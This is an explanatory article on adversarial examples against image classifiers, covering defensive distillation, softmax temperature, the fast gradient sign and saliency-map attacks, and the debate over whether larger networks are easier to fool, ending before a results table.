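# Defensive distillation against adversarial examples, and whether larger models are easier to attack

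## Adversarial examples, softmax temperature and distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, a method of training neural networks to protect them against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gives a wrong answer. The defence stopped the attacks of the time, but other researchers broke it within a year. A related claim is that a larger network gives an attacker more to exploit (a larger "attack surface"), so distilling a large model into a small one should make it safer.

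The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled the original correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon". The two pictures look the same to a person. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although researchers had fooled simpler classifiers, such as spam filters, in similar ways since at least 2004.

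An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. Papernot and colleagues give the example of altering a handwritten cheque so that a network reads a larger sum than the writer put down. Targeted attacks are harder, and how hard depends on the target, since a 4 is presumably easier to pass off as a 9 than as a 0. A success rate alone does not necessarily show how the target was chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports three results for each attack: one for a wrong class picked at random, one for the easiest wrong class and one for the hardest.

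Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the value of each parameter. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attackers are more realistic, but most tests of defences assume a white-box attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this. A defence should hold against someone who knows exactly how it works (cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle), and a model that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box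 ones, but not necessarily the reverse. Keeping a model secret gives little protection anyway, because an attacker can train a substitute network, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and try them on the real target. These examples often work on the target too, an effect that researchers call transfer.

### Measuring the change and the robustness

"Slightly" needs a number. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. It has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Three measures of change are common:

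- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add the squares, take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 by all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and an L∞ distance of 0.1. The second change is therefore larger by L0 and L2 but smaller by L∞. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. The measures also reveal different weaknesses, since a model that resists a faint change spread over the whole image may still be fooled by a strong change in a few pixels.

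Whether a small change to an image fools a network depends on the change's direction as well as its size, and a change in a random direction almost never fools it. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and searched for the smallest changes that would fool it. An average change of 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, equal to an L2 distance of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

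From these distances come two ways to score a model. One is the smallest change that fools it. For an image x with correct class y, and a classifier C, this is the size of the smallest δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

where p stands for the chosen measure (0, 2 or ∞). Averaging over many test images gives a score for the whole model. The other is robust accuracy. Here the tester fixes a limit, ε, and counts the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, use the customary limits for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes: 8/255 in L∞, meaning eight of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, or 0.5 in L2.

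The average smallest fooling change and the robust accuracy at a fixed limit can rank models differently. Suppose that, on four test images, model A has smallest fooling changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12 in L∞, while model B has 0.03 on every image. A has the better average, 0.05 against 0.03. At a limit of 0.02, B has a robust accuracy of 100% and A only 50%. At 8/255, which is about 0.031, B drops to zero and A stays at 50%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting the whole curve of robust accuracy against the limit ε. The curve contains both scores, because its height at ε is the share of images whose smallest fooling change is larger than ε. Their measurements suggest that the problem arises in practice. When they moved the L2 limit away from the customary value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

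Neither score is easy to compute. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so testers run attacks and count how often the network is fooled. A successful attack proves that a fooling change exists, but a failed one is weak evidence that none does, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a good score can come from a strong model or a weak attack.

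### How the gradient guides an attacker

Attacking a network uses much the same calculus as training it. During training, a loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on input x with correct class y. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For an MNIST digit, this gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. A positive number means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative number means that darkening it does. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

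The simplest attack to use this list is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1. Every pixel then moves by exactly ε in whichever direction hurts the network, and the L∞ size of the change is ε. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no other change within that limit could do more damage. The targeted version replaces the correct class y with the attacker's chosen class t and subtracts instead of adding, so that the loss for t goes down:

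$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

A small change to every pixel can have a large effect because the effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with every weight equal to +0.1 or −0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.01 per pixel, or 7.84 in total. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.28, which is 1/28 as much. Over short distances, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for this method to work.

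With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A shift of 0.25 is plainly visible, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, so people can still read them.

The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed. It takes one step, assuming that the gradient at the starting point stays constant along the way, and doesn't look for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one, so they also rely on the gradient. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's size, but where the computed gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixels don't change.

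### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer computes one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In the general form that matters for distillation, the probability of class i is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

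where z_i is the logit for class i and T is the temperature. Ordinary networks use T = 1.

Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 2 into one of three classes and gives a logit of 10 to "2", 5 to "3" and 1 to "7". At T = 1 the exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 2.7, so "2" gets nearly all the probability. At T = 20 the network divides the logits by 20, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. Their exponentials are 1.649, 1.284 and 1.051, so the probabilities are nearly even.

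| Temperature | "2" (logit 10) | "3" (logit 5) | "7" (logit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9932 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 |
| T = 5 | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.108 |
| T = 20 | 0.414 | 0.322 | 0.264 |

Changing the temperature of a trained network changes how much probability goes to the lower-ranked classes, but the order of the classes is the same in every row, so the network's answer stays the same. As T grows without limit, all three probabilities approach one third.

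### Distillation as compression

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used temperature to compress models, not to defend them against attackers. The most accurate models were often very large networks, or ensembles that average the predictions of many networks, and these needed too much computation to run for a large number of users. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large model, the teacher.

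The student learns from soft labels. A hard label for the digit above would be just "2", while the teacher's soft label gives a probability for every digit and so also records that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will hardly ever mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. At T = 1, these probabilities are so close to zero that the differences between them have almost no influence on training, and raising the temperature makes the differences large enough to learn from.

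The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher in the usual way on hard labels.
2. Run it on a set of inputs, which may be the original training set, with a high temperature in its softmax, and record the soft labels.
3. Train the student to match those soft labels, with the same high temperature in its own softmax.
4. Set the student's temperature back to 1 for use.

Where the correct labels are available, it helps to add a second term to the student's loss that rewards the right answer at T = 1, usually with a much lower weight. The soft-label term then needs multiplying by T², for a reason that also shows what the student is learning. The gradient of that term with respect to the student's logit z_i is (q_i − p_i)/T, where q_i is the student's probability for class i and p_i the teacher's. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T. If the logits of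 each network also average zero, the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

with N the number of classes and v_i the teacher's logit. The 1/T² explains the correction. The bracket means that at high temperature the student is simply learning to copy the teacher's logits, which is what an earlier compression method by Rich Caruana and collaborators had done directly.

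On MNIST, a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when Hinton and colleagues trained it on hard labels, and 74 when they trained it on the teacher's soft labels at T = 20. The 146 is a fairly weak baseline, because that network was trained without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, while the teacher used several. Another experiment gives better evidence that soft labels carry information. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data, so the digit appeared only as a small probability in the soft labels for other digits. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

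The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, probably because a network that small cannot copy everything in the teacher's outputs and does better when it ignores the least likely classes.

The 30-unit student lacks capacity, the range of functions that a model can represent. Researchers usually approximate capacity by a network's width, depth or number of parameters. These counts are only a rough guide, since training may never find many of the functions that the network could represent. Hinton's students are designed to have less capacity than their teachers. Defensive distillation keeps the soft labels and high temperature but gives the student the same architecture as the teacher, and therefore the same capacity.

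## 2013–2015: why large networks came under suspicion

The suspicion that capacity itself makes a network easy to fool fits the first explanation researchers gave for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) wrote of "blind spots". A deep network is a highly non-linear function, so its output can change sharply between nearby inputs, and training corrects its answers only on the images in the training set. Between those images there might be small pockets where the answer is wrong. They suggested that these pockets are so rare that an ordinary test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so dense that almost every image lies close to one.

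KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018), an article on a data-science news site, describes and then rejects a view that compares adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Almost every real number is irrational, yet every interval, however short, contains a rational one. Adversarial examples would likewise be rare but close to every input, so random noise would almost never produce one, while an attacker could use the gradient to search for one. On this view, extra capacity should make a network more vulnerable, because a more flexible function has room for more pockets of adversarial examples.

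Early coverage presented adversarial examples as a fault of deep networks in particular, as when KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) attributed the flaw to "almost every deep neural network". But Szegedy and colleagues had also fooled softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Such a model has no sharp bends that could create small pockets of misclassified inputs.

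### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are too linear, rather than too non-linear. Their explanation is the reasoning behind the fast gradient sign method: small changes add up. In a weighted sum w·x with n inputs, a change η that shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

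where m is the average size of a weight. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. With an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 = 3.07. If every weight has size 0.1, changes with random signs typically move it by only 0.001 × √3,072, or about 0.06.

A shift of 3.07 can flip a confident answer. In a two-class model that answers "yes" when the score is above zero, a score of 3 means a confidence of 95%. The aligned change pushes that score just below zero, which flips the answer, although no colour value moves by more than about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps. The random change leaves the confidence at about 95%.

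The aligned change shifts the weighted sum √n times as much as the random one, which is 55 times here and 28 times for an MNIST digit. Having more inputs therefore helps the attacker, as long as the weights don't shrink to compensate. The formula also includes the size of the weights, but it has no term for hidden units or depth, because a weighted sum has neither.

Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. To test whether whole networks share the weakness of weighted sums, Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4 and changed it step by step in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The class scores followed nearly straight lines, with a few corners, and the wrong answers persisted over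 a wide range of step sizes. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the wrong answers would have come and gone as the step size changed.

The linearity explanation does not hold in its strict form. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. If local linearity fully explained adversarial examples, a clean image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This rules out exact linearity, but the network can still be almost linear along the path if the slope changes only a little at each boundary. The fast gradient sign method assumes a constant slope, and it still fooled the maxout network on most digits. Excessive linearity therefore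 works as a rough explanation of why such a quick attack succeeds, but less well as a full theory.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) offers a different account, in which overfitting again plays a part. In a simplified picture, all natural images lie on a flat sheet inside a much larger space, and the boundary between two classes cuts the sheet along a line. Tilting the boundary about that line doesn't change how any image on the sheet is classified, so accuracy stays the same, but it can bring the boundary so close to the images that a small step off the sheet crosses it. The paper links the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting and weak regularisation (regularisation is any restraint on training that discourages overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights). Of the early accounts, this one best supports the suspicion about large networks, because surplus capacity can make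 overfitting easier.

### The capacity claim and where it came from

Written out in full, the claim that large networks are easier to attack has four steps:

1. A network with more parameters can represent functions that vary more sharply.
2. Ordinary training leaves the network's behaviour away from the training data unconstrained.
3. A larger network will therefore have more small changes around each image that flip its answer.
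4. A smaller network is therefore safer.

It is not known who first claimed that larger networks are easier to attack, and parts of the claim are older than the term "adversarial example". Fu and Chen (1993), in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived a network's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, and analysed how the weights and the numbers of layers and nodes affect it. Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, cite that work for the claim that fewer nodes make a network less sensitive to small changes. They also write that a large parameter space "is considered one of the main suspects" in the vulnerability of neural networks, but don't say by whom. They describe the literature as contradictory, and their own experiments suggested that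 larger networks are harder to attack.

Defensive distillation may have accidentally encouraged the suspicion of large networks. Papernot and colleagues introduced their intuition by noting that distillation transfers knowledge to smaller networks. Their own student network is as large as its teacher, but readers can easily forget this. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), wrongly describes the second network in defensive distillation as having "smaller size, better robustness".

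### Testing the premises

Step 1 is true as a statement about what is possible. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But this includes flat functions as well as steep ones, and Goodfellow and colleagues used the theorem to argue for more capacity. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay constant around each training image and also give different images different scores. A network with a hidden layer can do both, although training may not find such a function, and ordinary training doesn't require one.

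Steepness alone is also a poor guide to vulnerability, which depends on how steep the score is relative to its distance from the boundary. Suppose the earlier weighted sum with 3,072 inputs starts from a score of 3. The smallest change per input that brings the score to zero is 3 divided by the sum of the weight sizes, or 3/307.2 = 0.0098. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the score ten times as steep but also raises the starting score to 30, so the smallest fooling change is still 0.0098.

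Step 2 has good support, but it applies to small models too. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the usual loss function has no term that makes probabilities spread out evenly on inputs away from the training data. Papernot and colleagues made a related criticism but blamed the labels. They argued that hard labels force overconfident predictions and leave most of the architecture unconstrained during training, and they proposed changing the labels.

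An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives only limited evidence against deep networks. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, and softmax regression on only 59.8%. Most of this gap disappeared when they changed only the maxout network's last layer, replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which cut its error rate to 68%. The experiment also tested the classifiers on inputs far from the data, while adversarial examples lie close to it.

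Being small doesn't protect a model from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, with one weight per pixel and fewer than 800 parameters. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, and 99% after the fast gradient sign method changed pixels by 0.25. On all ten digits, softmax regression also failed more often than the much larger maxout network. But this comparison is unfair to the small model, because the attack is exact for a two-class linear model and only approximate for a deep network. A stronger attack would probably have made the maxout network fail about as often, so these results don't establish whether being large helps.

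Karpathy's experiment separates the number of weights from their size. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained linear classifiers on them, each with 12.3 million weights. The best reached an accuracy of only 3.0% over the 1,000 classes. To make it answer "goldfish", he added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the image. He also varied the regularisation:

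- With very weak regularisation, accuracy was 2.8%. Images that looked virtually identical to the originals produced a confidence of 100% in the wrong class.
- With strong regularisation, accuracy fell to 1.6%, but the changes needed to fool the classifier became noticeable.

Every version had the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the difference. Strong regularisation shrinks m, the average weight, which can explain it under the linear formula. Karpathy was unsure whether the result carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had little success with a similar penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. At a strength of 0.0025, the network got stuck with over 5% error on the training set, and penalties weak enough to allow training gave no regularisation benefit.

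A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network is the best example of a low-capacity model that resists adversarial examples. Each of its units responds only to inputs near a particular point, and the network is less confident about inputs far from these points. Under the same change of 0.25, an RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It made no errors on the noise images. The resistance comes from the shape of the function, since softmax regression is also shallow but lacks this protection. RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with the same kind of unit, those resistant enough to be useful had high error on their training data.

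Other writers concluded that the problem is general. Zachary Lipton, in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, responded to the press coverage by arguing that nearly all machine-learning algorithms have the weakness. He wrote that it is easy to exploit in any model with "many features and many degrees of freedom", which comes close to the capacity claim. His examples, however, were logistic regression and decision trees. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, reported that he and his colleagues had found adversarial examples for every model they tried, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image. He added that the most resistant technique they had studied was deep learning with adversarial training.

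Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, which is hard to explain if they come from surplus capacity that each network fills in its own arbitrary way. Networks with different starting weights or training images should then have different blind spots, and averaging several networks should cancel most of them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start. Adversarial examples made for the whole group fooled it 91.1% of the time, and examples made for just one member still fooled the group 87.9% of the time.

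Different kinds of model even tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression. When both models answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. To explain this, the researchers proposed that networks trained on the same task all partly resemble the linear classifier for that task. They accepted that this doesn't account for every shared mistake. A large network could also have weaknesses of its own, but the shared ones don't depend on surplus capacity. The shared weaknesses also undermine step 4, because an attacker can craft examples on a large network and use them against a small one.

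### What "attack surface" means

In software security, a system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can act on it. For a web server, these include its open network ports, its login form and any page that accepts uploaded files. Closing an unused port or deleting an upload page makes the attack surface smaller.

Extra parameters do not enlarge the attack surface. An MNIST classifier takes in 784 pixel values whether it has ten thousand parameters or ten million, and someone who attacks it through its input can change only those values. A white-box attacker can also read the parameters, which helps in choosing a change, but must still make that change through the pixels. Removing half the hidden units leaves the attacker with the same 784 values to change. The attack surface does grow if the designer raises the image resolution or lets the model accept text as well as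 pictures. Raising the resolution increases the number of inputs, which is n in the linear formula.

A closer comparison is with bugs. A longer program may well contain more of them than a short one with the same login form, and an attacker can reach them all through that form. In this looser sense, a larger "attack surface" means more flaws behind the same inputs, and it could stand for several claims that researchers can measure:

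- The smallest change that fools the network is, on average, smaller for larger networks.
- Robust accuracy at a fixed limit ε is lower for larger networks.
- Of all the possible changes within the limit, a greater share fools a larger network.
- An attacker needs fewer queries or less computation to fool a larger network.

The third claim is closest to the everyday meaning of "more to exploit", and it could be true even if the second is false. An image with a thousand possible changes that fool the model lowers robust accuracy no more than an image with one. A white-box attacker with a good search method needs to find only one such change, but the number matters more to an attacker who has to guess.

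A fair test of any of these claims changes the size of the network and keeps the training data, training method and input resolution the same. To test whether distillation into a smaller network helps, researchers also need to compare the distilled student with a network of the same small size trained on hard labels. Otherwise they can't tell whether a difference came from the size or from the soft labels.

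## 2015–2016: the defensive distillation procedure and its first results

With defensive distillation, the defended and undefended networks are the same size and differ only in how they were trained. Comparing them can therefore show whether retraining on soft labels helps, but not whether smaller networks are safer.

Papernot and colleagues presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. They wanted a defence that barely changes the architecture, keeps the network's accuracy and speed, and protects inputs close to the training data. They therefore rejected weight penalties, which they expected to cause underfitting, and radial basis units, which make training harder.

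### The procedure

The defender first picks a temperature T, for example 20, and then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary hard labels, with its softmax at temperature T.
2. Run this network on the same training images, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those images and soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and put it into use. The first network has no further role.

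Defensive distillation trains both networks at temperature T, whereas the compression method of Hinton and colleagues trains the teacher in the usual way and raises its temperature only afterwards. The second network also learns from soft labels alone, without the hard-label term that helped in compression. No step uses an adversarial example, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack to expect. The defense adds one training run but doesn't slow the finished network.

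Defensive distillation trains a second network to imitate a first of the same design, with the aim of making the second respond more smoothly to changes in its input. Goodfellow and Papernot's blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* acknowledges that this may seem counterintuitive and explains that the first network learns from hard labels and the second from soft ones.

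### The second network is not smaller

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel describe the procedure as training two instances of the same network. Carlini and Wagner also state that the two are "identical in size" and that the defence does not produce smaller models.

Many descriptions wrongly associate defensive distillation with compression, probably because of the word "distillation". Activeloop's *Defensive Distillation* describes a transfer from a "larger, more complex model" to a "smaller, simpler model". Catak's *Defensive Distillation*, a course page for the publisher Manning, also describes a larger teacher and a smaller student. DeepAI's *Defensive Distillation* allows the student to have the same architecture but lists model compression among the benefits. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018),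 is more accurate. It describes the defence as extracting a network's knowledge and feeding it back to improve that network's own robustness.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that many models other than deep networks lack the capacity to resist adversarial examples, and that linear models in particular are unlikely ever to do so. Anyone who relies on the mistaken version could draw almost the opposite conclusion from defensive distillation's early success, that shrinking a network protects it. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, Papernot's group used the universal approximation theorem to argue that a deep network can at least represent a function that handles adversarial examples correctly. They also pointed out that a rival defence, Deep Contractive Networks, limits a network's capacity by penalising its sensitivity at each layer.

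### Soft labels and overconfidence

Papernot and colleagues gave three theoretical arguments for the defence, which they offered as a first step and not as a definitive case. One concerns the labels. If a label gives class i the probability p_i and the network answers q_i, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

For a hard label, the loss is −log q_t, where q_t is the probability the network gives the correct class t. The loss keeps falling until q_t reaches 1, however ambiguous the image is. This is why Papernot and colleagues blamed hard labels for overconfident predictions.

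They imagine a badly written 7 that resembles a 1, to which the first network gives probabilities of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Suppose the second network considers two possible answers for this image:

| Answer ("7", "1") | Loss on the hard label | Loss on the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

A fully confident answer can minimize the training loss with a hard label, but it increases the loss with a soft one. Papernot and colleagues therefore expected a network trained on soft labels to fit the training images less tightly and perform better on nearby inputs.

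But the same loss function raises a difficulty, which they acknowledged. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the soft label, which the second network can't affect. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. Ideal training would therefore reproduce the first network. Papernot and colleagues replied that real training only approximates the best solution and uses a finite number of examples. They added that the second network resisted attacks better in their experiments.

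This reply explains why the two networks might differ, especially between the training images, where nothing forces their outputs to match, but not why the difference should make the second network more robust.

### Temperature and the Jacobian

Another argument concerns the network's Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each output probability is to each pixel. If every entry is small, a small change to the image can change the probabilities only slightly, at least close to the original image.

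To see how temperature enters, write the softmax as q_i = exp(z_i/T)/g, where g is the sum of exp(z_l/T) over all classes l. The quotient rule gives the derivative with respect to pixel x_j:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{g^2}\left(\frac{1}{T}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\,e^{z_i/T}\, g \;-\; e^{z_i/T}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\,e^{z_l/T}\right)$$

Since exp(z_l/T)/g is just q_l, this simplifies to

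$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{q_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l q_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

The bracket is the difference between the rate at which the logit of class i changes with the pixel and the probability-weighted average of that rate over all classes. Temperature appears in the factor 1/T and in the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the magnitude of every entry in the Jacobian.

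That is correct once T is large compared with the logits. All the probabilities are then close to 1/N, where N is the number of classes, and doubling T roughly halves each entry. It isn't correct at every temperature. A confident network's softmax is already almost flat at T = 1, and heating it makes it steeper at first. Take the handwritten 2 with logits of 10, 5 and 1, and a pixel that raises the logit for "2" by one unit per unit of brightness without affecting the other two logits:

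| Temperature | Probability of "2" | Slope of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.0068 |
| T = 5 | 0.652 | 0.0454 |
| T = 20 | 0.414 | 0.0121 |
| T = 100 | 0.349 | 0.0023 |

At T = 20 the slope is still nearly twice what it was at T = 1.

The network is trained at a high temperature but runs at T = 1 afterwards. Papernot and colleagues suggested that it keeps its low sensitivity because training encodes this in the weights, which stay the same when the temperature drops. They presented this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis. The explanation depends on the logits staying fixed, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training at temperature T makes the logits about T times larger.

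### Stability of training

The remaining argument comes from learning theory. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. Shalev-Shwartz and collaborators proved that a stable method that also comes close to the lowest possible training loss will generalise, meaning that its expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable.

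Papernot and colleagues argued that a suitable temperature provides the stability. Suppose two training sets differ in one image. Each will produce a slightly different first network, but at a high temperature the two networks' soft labels will be nearly the same, so the second network will learn from nearly the same data in either case. They conceded that they had not strictly proved that distillation improves generalisation, and said such a proof is difficult for deep networks.

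Even a full proof would have settled little about whether the defence works. As T grows without limit, every soft label approaches 1/N for each class, whatever the training data, so the labels become perfectly stable but contain nothing for the network to learn. The theorem also concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, while an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors. Undefended MNIST networks already generalise well in the theorem's sense, with accuracies above 99%, yet attackers fool them easily.

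### The saliency-map attack

The researchers tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA is a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly.

JSMA computes the Jacobian for the current image and uses it to score the pixels. For pixel j, let α_j be the rate at which brightening the pixel raises the output for the target class, and let β_j be the sum of the rates for all the other classes. The score is

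$$S_j = \begin{cases} \alpha_j\,|\beta_j| & \text{if } \alpha_j > 0 \text{ and } \beta_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A useful pixel therefore has to raise the target class and lower the others taken together.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels, adding the two α values and the two β values. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition and scores zero. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. Larger groups might work better, but there are many more of them to score, and a 784-pixel image already has 306,936 pairs.

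In each round, the attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network outputs the target class or after 56 rounds, when it has changed 112 pixels.

The limit of 112 pixels comes from an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues showed altered MNIST digits to participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of digits with no more than 112 of their 784 pixels (14.29%) changed, even though these changes were often easy to see. Beyond that limit, the figure fell to 71%.

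JSMA made an undefended MNIST network assign the attacker's chosen class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32.

In the first paper, the attack computed its scores from the logits, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the scores less accurate. In the second, the researchers attacked distilled networks using the softmax probabilities instead, as they later confirmed to Carlini and Wagner. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target class's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others, which makes β exactly −α. The scoring rule then picks the pair of pixels that raises the target's probability fastest. If the defence flattens the probabilities, the attack has no other information for choosing pixels.

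### Attack success by temperature

Papernot and colleagues built one network for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10, each with nine layers. Without distillation they classified 99.51% and 80.95% of clean test images correctly. For each dataset the researchers drew 100 test images at random and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 targets per model. They repeated this for networks distilled at different temperatures. The table gives the share of targets that the attack reached:

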